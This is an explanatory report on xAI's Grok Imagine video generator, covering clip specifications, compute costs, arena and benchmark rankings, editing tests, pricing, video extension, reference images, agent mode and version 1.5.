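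### Lengths, shapes and inputs

*xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* and TestingCatalog (2026) give these specifications:

| | Apps, version 1.0 | API |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length | Up to 10 seconds | 1 to 15 seconds |
| Resolution | Up to 1,280 by 720 | 854 by 480 or 1,280 by 720 |
| Input | Text, with an optional image or video | Text, with an optional image or video |
| Sound | Dialogue, effects and music | Dialogue, effects and music |

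Only some users could make ten-second videos. Kocpc reported a six-second limit for free users, and *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* mentions that subscribers to X's Premium plan could make longer videos than other users.

Developers could also choose the aspect ratio (width to height). TestingCatalog lists seven, including widescreen (16:9), upright for phones (9:16) and square. Ethan He, who was still promoting the product on X at the end of January, posted a list that included an extra-wide 20:9. The current guide doesn't list 20:9 but offers 21:9 and 5:2. These choices apply to clips that start from text. If a developer sends a picture, the clip takes the picture's shape, according to xAI.

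A developer's software sends a prompt to the API and gets back a request number. It then checks every few seconds whether the video is ready, and when it is, receives a temporary link to the file. Chatbots can send an answer word by word as they produce it, but a diffusion model that makes all the frames together has no watchable video until it finishes.

The first Grok Imagine could only animate a still image. The API can produce a video from a text prompt alone. According to xAI's guide, version 1.5 does this by generating an opening frame from the prompt and then animating it, without showing the frame to the developer. The guide describes this process only for the 1.5 models, so the original API model may have worked the same way or may have generated the whole clip directly from text.

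### What longer and larger clips cost

As an illustration, suppose that Grok Imagine went from six seconds at 854 by 480 pixels to ten seconds at 1,280 by 720. xAI never published the old resolution. It was likely 480p, the API's smaller setting, but the November tester described an HD clip, so at least one earlier build could already produce higher-resolution video.

xAI has not published its compression or frame rate either, so the calculation below borrows Wan's compression and assumes 24 frames a second. Six seconds then take up 37 positions in time, and ten seconds take up 61. Each position needs about 1,600 tokens at the smaller size and 3,600 at the larger:

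37 × 1,600 = 59,200 tokens

61 × 3,600 = 219,600 tokens

The new clip has about 3.7 times as many tokens. With full attention, the number of comparisons in each layer rises about 14-fold, from 3.5 billion to 48 billion, and the network repeats them at each denoising step.

Most of the increase comes from the higher resolution. The larger frames alone would multiply the number of comparisons by about five, and the extra four seconds by 2.7.

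Total computation grows less than 14-fold because other parts of the network process each token separately, so their computation grows only 3.7-fold. If attention accounted for half of the computation for the short clip, the long clip would need almost nine times as much in total.

The API's longest clip, 15 seconds at 720p, would have about 328,000 tokens and need more than twice as many comparisons as a 10-second clip. This may be why xAI allowed 15-second clips only in the API, where developers pay by the second, and not in the apps, which many people use for free.

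Sparse attention can reduce this computation. Ethan He contrasted it with normal attention, which processes every token, whereas sparse attention skips many of the comparisons. Another method is to generate a small video and enlarge it with a second network. xAI does this for a cheaper variant of version 1.5, which makes 720p video and scales it up to 1080p. If 1.0 had enlarged its clips from 480p, the main model's only added work would have been the extra four seconds. xAI has not said whether 1.0 used either method.

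### Voices, motion and follow-up prompts

xAI put most emphasis on sound. It promised that "characters speak with emotional and expressive voices", as eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* (2026) quoted, and background music to match the scene. Two of its demonstration clips had voiced characters. To TechSpot (2026), they showed that lip syncing was still a problem. That is disappointing for a system that generates sound and picture together, since matching lips are one of the main benefits of doing so. Kocpc was more enthusiastic and called the realistic sound effects the most praised feature of the update. Both could be right, because viewers forgive a splash that comes slightly late more easily than a word that doesn't fit the mouth.

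xAI promised "sharper detail and smoother motion" and showed a 50-second film by Dogan Ural, its "creative ambassador". In it, an android wakes up, flies over a landscape and plays the cello for a large audience. At ten seconds per clip, the film needed at least five clips. The android looks consistent from shot to shot, partly because of the model and partly because of Ural's choice of shots. The flight is a fairly easy test of motion because few viewers know how a flying android should move. Playing the cello is a harder test because the bow and fingers have to match the notes.

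Other early examples came from users, including a cartoon, almost a minute long, of a man who spends the day at home drinking coffee and playing chess against himself. TechSpot notes that its maker combined several AI tools, so it is hard to tell how much Grok Imagine contributed.

Oliver Campbell, who works at the game company Capcom, put a cartoon character into a fast, realistic scene. He was impressed that the model could maintain the mixture at high speed, but the picture degraded over time and got "very messy at 10 seconds". If this one clip was typical, the weakest part of a 1.0 video was the extra seconds that xAI had just added. Madan's clip of a girl in an alley had also got worse in August 2025 as the scene moved away from the starting picture.

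xAI also announced a "huge leap in prompt following", which it had not done for version 0.9. It wrote that 1.0 understood follow-up prompts too, so that a user could ask for changes to a scene without starting again. eWeek adds that xAI recommended the tool for "everyday fun" such as animating pets or old family photos.

xAI did not provide measurements or a side-by-side comparison with version 0.9 for any of this. Instead, it quotes partners on the API page. Invideo, a video-making service, praised the "accuracy and fluidity" of the actions, and Flora, a design tool, the "physical realism". Both companies were building the model into their own products, so they had tried it seriously but also had a reason to recommend it.

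### Who writes the prompt?

A service can improve prompt following without a better video model by having a language model rewrite the user's prompt first. xAI used this kind of rewriting in its 2025 image API.

The rewriter expands a short request into a long description like those the video model was trained on. This matters more as clips get longer. "A dog runs along a beach" may be enough for six seconds, but the prompt for a ten-second clip also needs to describe what the dog does in the last four.

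Ethan He told Latent Space that Cosmos, a video model with 7 billion parameters, used a larger language model to rewrite its prompts. When he asked Cosmos for a happy sheep without rewriting, the result looked like crude computer graphics. With rewriting it looked beautiful, although nobody had trained the two models together. He called video diffusion models "kinda dumb" because they follow instructions so literally. He also thought language models were better than most people at prompting other AI models.

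Ethan He concluded from this that most of the recent improvement in video generators comes from language models, which is a much stronger claim. It is plausible for prompt following and for the events in a scene. It is less convincing for the other changes in 1.0, since no prompt can make a 480p model produce 720p frames or fix its lip movements. He had also just left video generation to work on language models, so he was explaining his own career choice.

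xAI has not documented whether 1.0 rewrites prompts. The old image API returned the rewritten text along with the picture. For a finished video, the response in xAI's guide contains a link, the duration, the model's name and the result of a content check, but no rewritten prompt. Developers therefore cannot see whether there was one.

Grok Imagine could handle follow-up prompts in two ways. If a user asks for a fox in the snow and then types "make it night", the second prompt means little by itself. A language model could combine the two prompts into "a fox in the snow at night" and have the video model generate a new clip. This would probably also change the fox and its movements, because the new clip would start from new noise unless the system reused the old noise. Alternatively, the system could edit the first clip, and xAI released a way to do that in the same week.

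### Editing a finished video

The API can edit an existing video from a written instruction. xAI's *Video Overview* gives the example of editing a short portrait video with the instruction "Give the woman a silver necklace".

Adding a necklace to a video of a woman is difficult because it has to follow her neck when she turns, disappear behind her hand when she raises it, and reflect light from the correct side. It must also look the same in every frame, while her face, her hair and the room stay unchanged. Removing an object is also difficult, because the model has to generate whatever was behind it and keep that background consistent as the camera moves.

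xAI advertised several kinds of editing:

- Users can add, remove or swap objects.
- They can change the season, the weather or the light, for example from sunshine to fog.
- They can change an object's color, which xAI suggested for showing products.
- They can give the whole video a new visual style.
- They can turn black-and-white line drawings into moving scenes.
- They can animate a character with a performance of their own.

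The last of these, "Add Performance", is a cheap form of motion capture. Film studios put markers on an actor and transfer the recorded movements to a digital character. The model instead has to extract the gestures and expressions from ordinary video and fit them to a body that may have different proportions. If the character is a crocodile and the performer touches their nose, the crocodile's hand has to travel much further. xAI did not explain what users have to supply. Since the editing tool takes one video and a prompt, they probably film themselves and ask the model to replace them with the character.

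xAI has not explained the method behind its editing either. One common approach is to give the network the tokens of the source video next to the noisy tokens of the new one. Attention then lets each part of the new clip copy from the matching part of the old one. This doubles the number of tokens and requires about four times as many comparisons.

That may explain why xAI accepts at most 8.7 seconds of video for editing, although the API can generate 15 seconds. A source and a result of 8.7 seconds each add up to 17.4 seconds. The limit also means that the API can't edit a full ten-second clip from the apps, which is 1.3 seconds too long. xAI published this figure in May 2026, and the limit at launch may have been different.

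An edited video keeps the length, aspect ratio and resolution of the original, except that the API reduces any resolution above 720p. Ethan He recalled that people on X uploaded a clip with the instruction "Edit this video to be one minute". He said they had misunderstood what video editing does, but he thought it was reasonable to want this.

In November 2026 xAI still sent developers to grok-imagine-video to edit or extend existing videos, although version 1.5 could handle most other tasks.

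### 1.245 billion videos

xAI announced with version 1.0 that Grok Imagine had generated 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days. That is 41.5 million a day, or about 480 every second. In August 2025 Musk had reported a little over 20 million images in a day, so people were now making twice as many videos as they had made pictures then. If the average clip lasted six seconds, the month's output would take 237 years to watch.

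The 30 days began in early January, and xAI released 1.0 at the end of them, so the figure doesn't measure 1.0's popularity. Earlier versions must have made most of the videos, although some users had the ten-second update from January 21.

It does show why the extra length and resolution were expensive for xAI. If each clip took 17 seconds to generate, as reporters found in August, about 8,000 clips would have been in progress at any moment. Under the assumptions used above, moving all of them to ten seconds at 720p would have required between 3.7 and 14 times as much computation. xAI avoided part of that increase by keeping free users at six seconds.

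xAI did not say how many people made the videos, how many clips a typical request produced or how many anyone kept. It also gave no breakdown by content. The period covered most of January, when regulators in several countries were investigating Grok's sexualised pictures, and Social Media Today asked how many of the 1.245 billion were "adult in nature" and how many showed people who had not agreed to appear in them. xAI's announcement has no answer to either question.

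## How version 1.0 compared on quality, speed and price

xAI's API page shows Grok Imagine in first place among text-to-video models, using ranks from the Artificial Analysis video arena. The only other models in the table are from Google and OpenAI, ranked 4, 5, 9 and 12, so the second- and third-place models are missing. LMArena, a similar public voting site since renamed Arena, had Grok Imagine in fourth place.

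### How votes become scores

On LMArena's video page, a user enters a prompt, with or without a picture, gets clips from two anonymous models and votes for one, as Arena explains. The share of votes a model wins would be a poor score, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents wins more often. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, therefore use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each competitor a strength s and assumes that A beats B with probability

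s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A computer searches for the strengths that make the actual votes as probable as possible. If A is twice as strong as B, it should win two votes out of three. The sites then convert the strengths to the Elo scale from chess, with R = 400 · log₁₀(s) + a constant. On that scale, A's expected share of wins against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

When two models have equal scores, each is expected to win 50 percent of their matchups. A lead of 100 points raises the expected win rate to 64 percent, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91 percent. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these percentages, so each site can choose its own. According to Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the company currently sets one of the Kling models to 1,000 in its text-to-video rankings. A score of 1,400 at LMArena therefore can't be compared with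 one of 1,100 at Artificial Analysis.

### A very small lead

At launch, Grok Imagine 1.0 ranked first on Artificial Analysis in both text-to-video and image-to-video, ahead of Runway Gen-4.5, Kling 2.5 Turbo and Google's Veo 3.1, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. On LMArena, it ranked first in image-to-video with 1,400 points, against 1,395 for Veo 3.1, and fourth in text-to-video with 1,362, behind Veo 3.1 (1,371) and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro (1,369).

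Put into the formula, the LMArena scores give these expected shares against Veo 3.1:

Image-to-video: 1 / (1 + 10^(−5/400)) = 50.7 percent

Text-to-video: 1 / (1 + 10^(9/400)) = 48.7 percent

Grok Imagine would win about 507 of 1,000 votes when both models animated a picture and 487 when both started from text, differences few users would notice.

These differences may be due to chance. On January 27, Arena (2026) gave xAI's text-to-video model 1,357 points (±12) after 7,147 votes and put its possible rank anywhere from first to seventh. In the image-to-video list of February 10, xAI's model had 1,402 points (±9) and Google's best model had 1,401 (±12). Distinguishing a true 50.7 percent share of votes from an even split would take roughly 18,500 votes between those two models alone, and xAI's model had 13,668 in total, against all opponents.

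A second xAI model was sixth on the February list with 1,380 points. It was probably the same generator at 480p, since Arena now lists the two resolutions separately. If so, the 22-point gap means the 720p version would win about 53 percent of votes against the 480p version, so more than doubling the pixels helped only a little.

### Did voters hear the sound?

Voters at Artificial Analysis probably didn't hear sound when version 1.0 came first. Kling 2.5 Turbo, one of its closest rivals in that ranking, made silent videos, and Artificial Analysis now ranks silent clips and clips with sound separately. LMArena ranks them together, and its current list puts Veo 3 with audio ten places above Veo 3 without it. Sound may have helped Grok Imagine there against silent models, though Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro also had sound.

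Later rankings are better evidence of the sound's quality, and they suggest that it gave the model no advantage over other models with sound. In June 2026, grok-imagine-video, the original API model, ranked 11th on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* and fourth without audio. In August, it ranked 11th on the *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* and fifth without audio.

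It is less clear that the sound was bad. Based on the June scores, Grok Imagine was level with Kling 3.0 Omni at 1080p without audio and would win 47 percent of votes against it with audio. Against the ordinary Kling 3.0 at 1080p, it would win about 48 percent with or without audio. Many models were so close together on the list with audio that a model could drop seven places by losing 20 points.

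Voters also don't give a reason for their choice. In January 2026, the Artificial Analysis voting page let them pick only the left video or the right one. If one clip shows a convincing horse galloping in the wrong direction and the other shows a stiff horse galloping in the right one, a voter who picks the first has weighed picture quality, motion and prompt following together, and nobody can tell which decided the vote. Artificial Analysis now ranks models separately on prompts for lip syncing, physics, camera control and so on, which narrows what voters are judging, but each vote is still a single overall preference.

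Artificial Analysis has also changed whose votes it counts. As late as August 2026, it described its rankings as based on users' votes. It now counts only votes from evaluators it has screened. They must play each clip for at least eight seconds before voting and are asked to wear headphones when a clip has sound. About one comparison in five is a check with an obvious answer. The launch ranking of version 1.0 probably had fewer safeguards.

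### Editing, according to xAI

xAI ran its own test of video editing, in which human raters compared Grok Imagine's edits with those of two rivals, all at 1,280 by 720 pixels. The source videos came from IVEBench, a public collection of 600 videos with editing instructions. The table shows how often the raters preferred Grok Imagine.

| Opponent | Overall | Instruction following | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
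| Kling O1 | 57% | 53.1% | 60.6% |
| Runway Aleph | 64.1% | 57.4% | 63.1% |

xAI does not give the number of ratings or raters, or say how many of the 600 videos it used. It also does not explain what happened to ties. If the raters had judged each of the 600 videos once, chance could shift a result by about four percentage points in either direction. The overall win against Kling O1 would then be solid, but the 53.1 percent for instruction following would not. With only 100 ratings, even the 57 percent could be luck.

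The overall result against Runway Aleph is higher than both sub-scores, so the raters may have cared about something xAI did not list, such as picture quality.

Still, public votes support xAI's comparison with Aleph. In Arena's editing ranking of June 29, 2026, which Agentpedia reproduces, grok-imagine-video ranked fourth of seven with 1,264 points and Aleph ranked last with 1,194. A 70-point lead corresponds to winning about 60 percent of head-to-head votes, close to the 64.1 percent xAI reported.

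### Two independent editing tests

Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VEFX-Bench*, tested ten editing systems on 300 tasks in April, before version 1.5 existed. They trained an AI model on people's ratings of 4,200 edited videos and used it to score the results from 1 to 4. Grok Imagine was the best of the ten at leaving the rest of the video unchanged, scoring 3.376 against 2.976 for Kling O1, but it scored lower than Kling O1 on following the instruction, with 2.606 against 3.040. In xAI's test, Grok Imagine also beat Kling O1 on consistency, but it narrowly won on following instructions too.

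Its overall place depends on how one combines the scores. A plain average would put Grok Imagine third. But a system that returned every video untouched, in perfect quality, would score 1 for following instructions and 4 for both of the other qualities, for an average of 3, which is better than half of the systems in the test. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues converted each score to a number between 0 and 1 and calculated

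1 + 3 · (i² · r · e)^(1/4)

where i stands for instruction following, r for rendering quality and e for leaving the rest alone. If i is 0, the result is 1, the lowest possible. By this measure Grok Imagine was fifth, behind two Kling models, Runway Gen-4.5 and Seedance 2.0. It did well at changing styles and objects and adding visual effects, and worse at changing the camera's movement or angle.

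Liu, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *V2V-Bench*, compared Grok Imagine with Veo 3.1 and the open model Open-Sora 2 that June. Their benchmark has 81 editing tasks on clips of about eight seconds, and the main results cover 41 of them. Software scored the edited videos on 11 dimensions, mostly by comparing them with the originals. Some of the averages were:

| | Grok Imagine | Veo 3.1 | Open-Sora 2 |
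|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the outlines of objects | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Keeps the original motion | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Matches the instruction | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Changes the style as asked | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Picture quality | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Smooth motion | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Grok Imagine scored highest on seven dimensions, including all six designed for editing. This mainly shows that it preserves the source video well, as VEFX-Bench also found. Four of the six editing dimensions measure only how closely the result resembles the original, so an untouched copy would score perfectly on them. Even with zero on the other two, the copy would average 0.67, compared with 0.69 for Grok Imagine and 0.52 for Veo 3.1. The scores for matching the instruction are practically tied.

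Three people judged 40 further edits as a check on the software. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.905 between the software and the people on the six editing dimensions (1 would mean the same order), and 0.688 on all 11. But their published win rates give 0.905 only if style transfer, one of the six, is replaced with preservation of the original colors. With style transfer included, the correlation is 0.71. On picture quality, the software rated Grok Imagine above Veo 3.1 for these edits, while the people clearly preferred Veo.

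The human raters thought Grok Imagine followed instructions better than Veo, a difference the software could hardly detect. Two of the raters gave the same answer 96 percent of the time, but the third agreed with each of them only about 55 percent of the time.

Grok Imagine also failed the benchmark's technical check in all 41 tasks because it returned 185 frames for every 192 it received. Liu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty with long videos, which seems unlikely for a model that can generate 15 seconds of video. It's only a guess, but the model's compressor may treat the first frame separately and group the others in eights. Such a compressor can handle 1 + 8 × 23 = 185 frames, but the next possible length is 193, so Grok Imagine may drop the seven frames that don't fill a group.

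The paper calls the model "Grok-Imagine-Video", without a version number. That is the original model's API name, so the results probably apply to version 1.0, not 1.5.

### Motion and sound

*Beyond Time Shifts* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the sound in generated videos matches the picture. Six models generated videos from 185 prompts about physical events, and an AI judge scored the match. Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 scored highest. The paper calls xAI's entry "Grok-3", which is the name of a chatbot, so it is unclear which version of Grok Imagine was tested.

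When people compared two soundtracks for the same video, the judge's choice matched theirs only 72 percent of the time. The judge processes the clips at 140 by 140 pixels, which is enough to show an axe hitting a log but hardly enough to show lip movements. TechSpot's complaint about the lip syncing in xAI's own examples is therefore still the more direct evidence about speech.

Google had people compare its Gemini Omni Flash with competing image-to-video models on 355 pictures and prompts from VBench, an established set of video tests. DeepLearning.AI's *google pairs nano banana update with video api* reports that Google's model tied for first place with Grok-Imagine-Video and Kling. Because Google had no reason to favor xAI, the tie supports xAI's high image-to-video ranks at launch. On a set of 1,003 text prompts, Google's model came first outright.

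Of the three tests, only V2V-Bench isolates motion, and it measures only the smoothness of edited clips. People preferred Veo 3.1 on smoothness by a very small margin.

### How long a clip took

xAI timed every model on the same ten prompts, ten times each, and reported the median, the middle value of the 100 results. All clips were eight seconds long at 720p. It used its own API for Grok Imagine, Google's for Veo and OpenAI's for Sora, but reached the other models through fal.ai, a reseller. Any delay at fal.ai therefore counted against xAI's rivals.

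Grok Imagine took an average of 110.1 seconds to generate a video in Artificial Analysis's measurements, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, which does not give the length of the clips. Four other models took between 39.1 seconds (Vidu Q2) and 448.4 seconds (Sora 2 Pro).

A few slow clips can raise the average generation time well above the median. If 90 clips take 60 seconds each and ten are delayed in a queue and take 560, the median is 60 seconds and the average is 110. A developer who wants to know how long a typical clip takes needs the median, but one who promises customers a video within two minutes should also consider the slow clips.

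Artificial Analysis now uses medians too, so the "average" at launch may also have been a median. It requests a clip every two hours and combines three days of results, so its figures also cover busy periods. Its standard clip is ten seconds long. If that was already true in January, its clips were a quarter longer than xAI's and would have taken longer to make for that reason alone.

Reporters had waited about 17 seconds for a clip in the app in August 2025. The 110-second wait is about 6.5 times as long, which is plausible for a longer and probably larger video, but the comparison is rough because the August clips came from a different model on a different service. Speed was no longer Grok Imagine's clearest strength, at least through the API.

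### What a clip cost

xAI charged $4.20 per minute of video, with sound included. That is 7 cents a second, or 70 cents for a ten-second clip. These were the prices and generation times at launch, as far as *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* gives them:

| Model | Price per minute | Price of ten seconds | Average generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | $4.20 | $0.70 | 110.1 seconds |
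| Kling 2.5 Turbo, silent | $4.20 | $0.70 | 89.2 seconds |
| Veo 3.1 | $12 | $2 | not given |
| Sora 2 Pro | $30 | $5 | 448.4 seconds |
| MiniMax Hailuo 2.3 | not given | not given | 167.1 seconds |
| Vidu Q2 | not given | not given | 39.1 seconds |

The low price matters because people rarely keep the first clip. A developer could make seven Grok Imagine clips for the $5 that one Sora 2 Pro clip cost. If one clip in five from either model is usable, spending $5 gives a 20 percent chance of at least one usable clip with Sora 2 Pro and a 79 percent chance with Grok Imagine. Any difference in quality between the two models on LMArena was far too small to outweigh that advantage.

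The price advantage over Google is less clear. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Veo 3.1 at $24 a minute, twice the launch figure, and Veo 3.1 Fast at $9. Both prices were for 1080p video, which Grok Imagine 1.0 could not make. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so Veo 3.1 Fast was slightly cheaper per pixel than Grok Imagine. It also scored 11 points higher with sound, though that difference is within the margin of error.

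The open model LTX-2 Fast also produced sound and cost less than Grok Imagine, at $2.40 a minute, or 40 cents for ten seconds. Based on the June scores, though, people would have preferred Grok Imagine about 70 percent of the time.

### Where version 1.0 ranks now

Grok Imagine's text-to-video score at Arena hardly changed after the launch. It was 1,357 in late January, 1,358 on March 6 and 1,357 on May 12, based on 108,058 votes by then. But its rank fell from fourth to sixth and then to eighth as higher-scoring models arrived. The biggest arrivals that spring were ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0, which *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists as the top two on both Arena and Artificial Analysis. In May, ByteDance's model led xAI's by 100 points, so Grok Imagine would have won only 36 percent of votes against it.

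Arena's image-to-video ranking of December 1, 2026 puts the 720p model 15th of 51, with 1,410 points. At launch it was first, with ten points fewer. The 480p model is 19th, and xAI's own version 1.5 is among the models that have passed both.

The leader, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, has 1,510 points, again a lead of 100. Its median price is 70 cents per video, compared with 56 cents for Grok Imagine (eight seconds at 7 cents a second). Among the models for which Arena has enough price data, no cheaper model scores higher than Grok Imagine 1.0.

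## Longer scenes, reference images and version 1.5 after February 2026

Version 1.0 clips were limited to ten seconds in the apps, and the model generated each one without any information about the previous clip. In March 2026, after OpenAI had dropped Sora, Musk wrote, "The next Grok Imagine release will be epic," Bloomberg Law reported. xAI worked on ways to make longer scenes that spring and replaced the video model in June.

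### Continuing a clip

Users who wanted a longer video could already save the last frame of a clip and animate it as the start of the next. Ethan He told Latent Space that this sometimes works, but the picture gets worse after a few rounds. Each new clip starts with the flaws of the saved frame and adds its own. If each handover kept 95 percent of the fine detail, a one-minute video made of ten six-second clips would have 63 percent left at the end.

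A single frame also leaves out motion and sound. A still of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling, and a character's voice may change in the next clip. Ethan He recalled that Google's Veo 3 used the last second of the previous clip, which he considered only slightly better. One second is enough to show the ball's direction, but the model can't use it to recreate a person who left the scene ten seconds earlier.

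xAI's video extension, he said, draws on all the clips generated so far, including who is speaking and which objects have appeared. The feature reached paying users of the Grok app around the beginning of March, according to BASENOR's *Grok Can Now Extend AI Videos* (2026). They could continue from any frame they chose, as LatestLY reported, and not only from the last. That is useful for a model whose clips tend to fall apart near the end, because a user can go back to the last good moment and continue from there.

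Developers gained the ability to extend videos through the Grok API on March 24, by up to ten seconds per request, according to BASENOR's *Grok API Now Supports Multi-Image Video & Extension* (2026). xAI's *Video Extension*, a guide updated in October, lists a required source length of 2 to 15 seconds and a maximum output resolution of 720p.

The longest possible result is therefore 25 seconds, which is too long to send back for another extension. A developer who wants a full minute has to trim the video to its last 15 seconds or less before submitting it again. The model then has no access to the opening unless xAI stores it, which the guide does not mention. Ethan He's description of a model that uses the whole history may be accurate for the app, but the API accepts at most 15 seconds of it.

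### What a long memory costs

The lower of Ethan He's figures for Cosmos is 50,000 tokens for five seconds of video. At that rate, fifty seconds take 500,000 tokens and an hour takes 36 million. Attention comparisons grow with the square of the number of tokens, so fifty seconds need a hundred times as many as five.

Extending a video takes less computation than generating it all again, because a system can store its results for the old tokens and compute only the new ones. To add five seconds to a fifty-second film, however, a model still has to compare each of the 50,000 new tokens with all 550,000. That makes 27.5 billion comparisons per layer, while a separate five-second clip needs 2.5 billion.

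Ethan He did not explain how xAI kept this under control, but he described FramePack, a published method that keeps the most recent second in full and compresses frames more the older they are. If the most recent second took 10,000 tokens and each earlier second took half as many as the one after it, the total would stay below 20,000 however long the film ran. But a second from 14 seconds back would have less than one token, too little to reconstruct a face. Compressing older frames more gradually would help but use more tokens. He expects models to learn which parts of the history to keep.

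He led a small xAI team working on world models, by which he means video that responds to a user in real time and can continue for minutes or hours. Extension was the team's first step towards that, and it also proved popular with people who only wanted longer films.

### Reference images

Ethan He also helped build reference-to-video, a feature that lets the user supply up to seven pictures of people, objects or places along with the prompt. His reason for it was that when a character from the first scene returns in the last, the model needs only the character's appearance and doesn't have to process everything in between. One of his own demonstrations combined Albert Einstein, Tesla's robot Optimus and himself.

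With Wan's compression, seven 720p pictures take up about 25,000 tokens, or a twentieth of what Cosmos used for fifty seconds of video. The comparison is rough because the two models compress differently.

Reference images came to the API on March 24, the same day as extension. A reference only determines what a person or thing looks like, as xAI's *Reference-to-Video* explains, and need not appear as a frame. A woman photographed in an office can therefore walk into the new clip from behind a tree. In image-to-video, by contrast, the clip opens with the user's picture. BASENOR described the reference feature as stitching seven images into one video, which wrongly implies a slide show. xAI suggests the feature for trying on clothes, placing products and telling stories with recurring characters.

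Reference images carry over appearance but not events. If a character breaks a window in scene two, a portrait of the character will not keep the window broken in scene five. The user has to mention the damage in the prompt or supply a picture of it. One of the podcast's hosts asked what happens when a film needs a hundred references instead of seven. Ethan He agreed that references were an intermediate solution, and would prefer a model that looks back to a character's first appearance by itself.

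### The Agent beta

xAI's next step was to have a language model do the planning. Musk announced a test version of Grok Imagine's agent mode on X on a Thursday, according to BASENOR's *Grok Launches 'Imagine Agent Mode' Beta* (2026). The day was probably April 30, since the article already had an update by May 7. Access opened gradually to subscribers of SuperGrok and the more expensive Heavy plan, without a formal announcement from xAI, as a report reposted on longform.social noted.

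The user types a short brief into a large workspace, or canvas, on Grok's website. The agent plans the scenes and shots, generates pictures and clips, edits them and joins them with transitions. According to Codersera's *Grok Imagine Agent Mode* (2026), each step appears as a separate item on the canvas so the user can follow the work. Ethan He said users can also do parts of the work themselves.

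This was his answer to people who had asked the editing tool for a one-minute clip. An agent can interpret such a request and divide it into scenes. It can also use ordinary software for jobs that video models do badly, such as putting a line of text on screen at an exact moment.

The hosts tried the agent during the interview. It generated pictures, then wrote code to join the footage with FFmpeg, a free video-processing program. The video ran 36 seconds, though they had wanted a minute. One host was impressed, and the other thought the technology was not very good yet.

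The second host also raised the more basic objection that if a language model does the planning, anyone can take the best one available and have it call Grok Imagine through the API. Ethan He thought that training the two together might still help, because the language model could learn how to prompt that particular video model. But he had also said that Cosmos benefited greatly from a prompt rewriter without any joint training, which supports the host's objection.

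Video agents are expensive because they generate many variations. A one-minute film needs six ten-second clips, which cost $4.20 at the API price of version 1.0. With five attempts at each clip, the film would cost $21, plus the cost of running the language model. Ethan He expected companies to pay once the results were good enough for advertisements, and predicted that video agents would be a big hit by the end of 2026.

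### Version 1.5

In early June 2026 xAI released a preview of Grok Imagine Video 1.5 through the API. It animated a still picture at up to 720p, using a text prompt to guide camera movement, pacing and atmosphere, according to The Decoder's *xAI updates Grok Imagine to 1.5*. On June 16 the model left preview, and a faster variant, 1.5 Fast, came to Grok's website and apps.

xAI's claims match the complaints about version 1.0 fairly closely. Reviewers had found bad lip syncing in xAI's own examples, and xAI now promised clearer speech that was "better synced". A tester's clip had degraded by its tenth second, and xAI now wrote that movement "holds together over the length of a clip", with fewer distortions and more believable weight and momentum. The company published no measurements of speech or motion.

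xAI says version 1.5 Fast makes a six-second 720p clip in about 25 seconds, compared with more than 40 for the previous model. It called this almost double the speed, but that description would fit only if the previous model took closer to 50 seconds, since 40 seconds would make the new one just 1.6 times as fast. Version 1.5 Fast still takes about four seconds to generate each second of video, which is far from the real-time video that Ethan He's team had in mind. The 25-second figure applies only to the Fast variant, not to the standard model.

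In June, the model still could not make 1080p video. It also needed a starting image, although the older API model could begin from text. WinBuzzer's *AI VIdeo* (2026) called the resolution the clearest obstacle to professional use.

xAI removed both on July 31, with xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026). Users could now start from a prompt alone. They could also make native 1080p clips, which means that the model generates the full resolution itself and does not enlarge a smaller video. SpaceXSI's release notes list 1080p for clips that start from text or a picture, but not for those made from references.

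The July update also brought reference images to version 1.5 and added voices. A user can combine a picture of a character with a voice to keep both the same from scene to scene. This addresses voices that change between clips more directly than a longer memory does. In the API, developers could choose among preset voices but could not upload their own recordings, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), and only selected partners in the United States had access. xAI gave no reason, but the restriction does make it harder to fake a real person's speech.

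Public votes suggest that version 1.5 is a modest improvement over version 1.0. In Arena's December image-to-video ranking, version 1.0 is 100 points behind the leader, and version 1.5 scores between them. Voters would therefore prefer version 1.5 to version 1.0 in 50 to 64 percent of direct comparisons.

### Packing a toothbrush

Arena's voters pick the clip they prefer, which may not be the one that shows events correctly. *EGO2ACT*, an October 2026 benchmark by Irawan, Parlambang and colleagues, tests for correctness. It gave six video models a photograph of a real scene and a goal, such as packing a capped tube of toothpaste and a folded toothbrush into a travel case. Each model had to generate a first-person video of hands doing the job. The prompt did not list the steps, so the model had to infer that the case must be open before anything can go in.

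The benchmark has 110 tasks from kitchens, offices and other everyday places. Each model made three videos per task. For comparison, people recorded themselves succeeding at each task three times and failing three times.

Three raters, who did not know which model had made which video, scored the results for 25 of the tasks. They divided each task into small steps. For every step they checked whether the hand started the action, carried it out and reached the right end state, and stopped at the first failure. They judged the physics in a similar way, but only for steps that the video attempted. The overall score of a video is

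S = √(T · P)

where T is task completion and P is physics. A video that completes half of the task with perfect physics would get √(50 × 100), or about 71. These were the averages:

| | Task completion | Physics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, successful attempts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| People, failed attempts | 59.6 | 94.1 | 73.4 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 67.8 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| Kling 3 Pro | 59.3 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
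| MiniMax H3 | 61.2 | 55.8 | 55.3 |
| Grok Imagine 1.5 | 56.6 | 47.9 | 49.9 |
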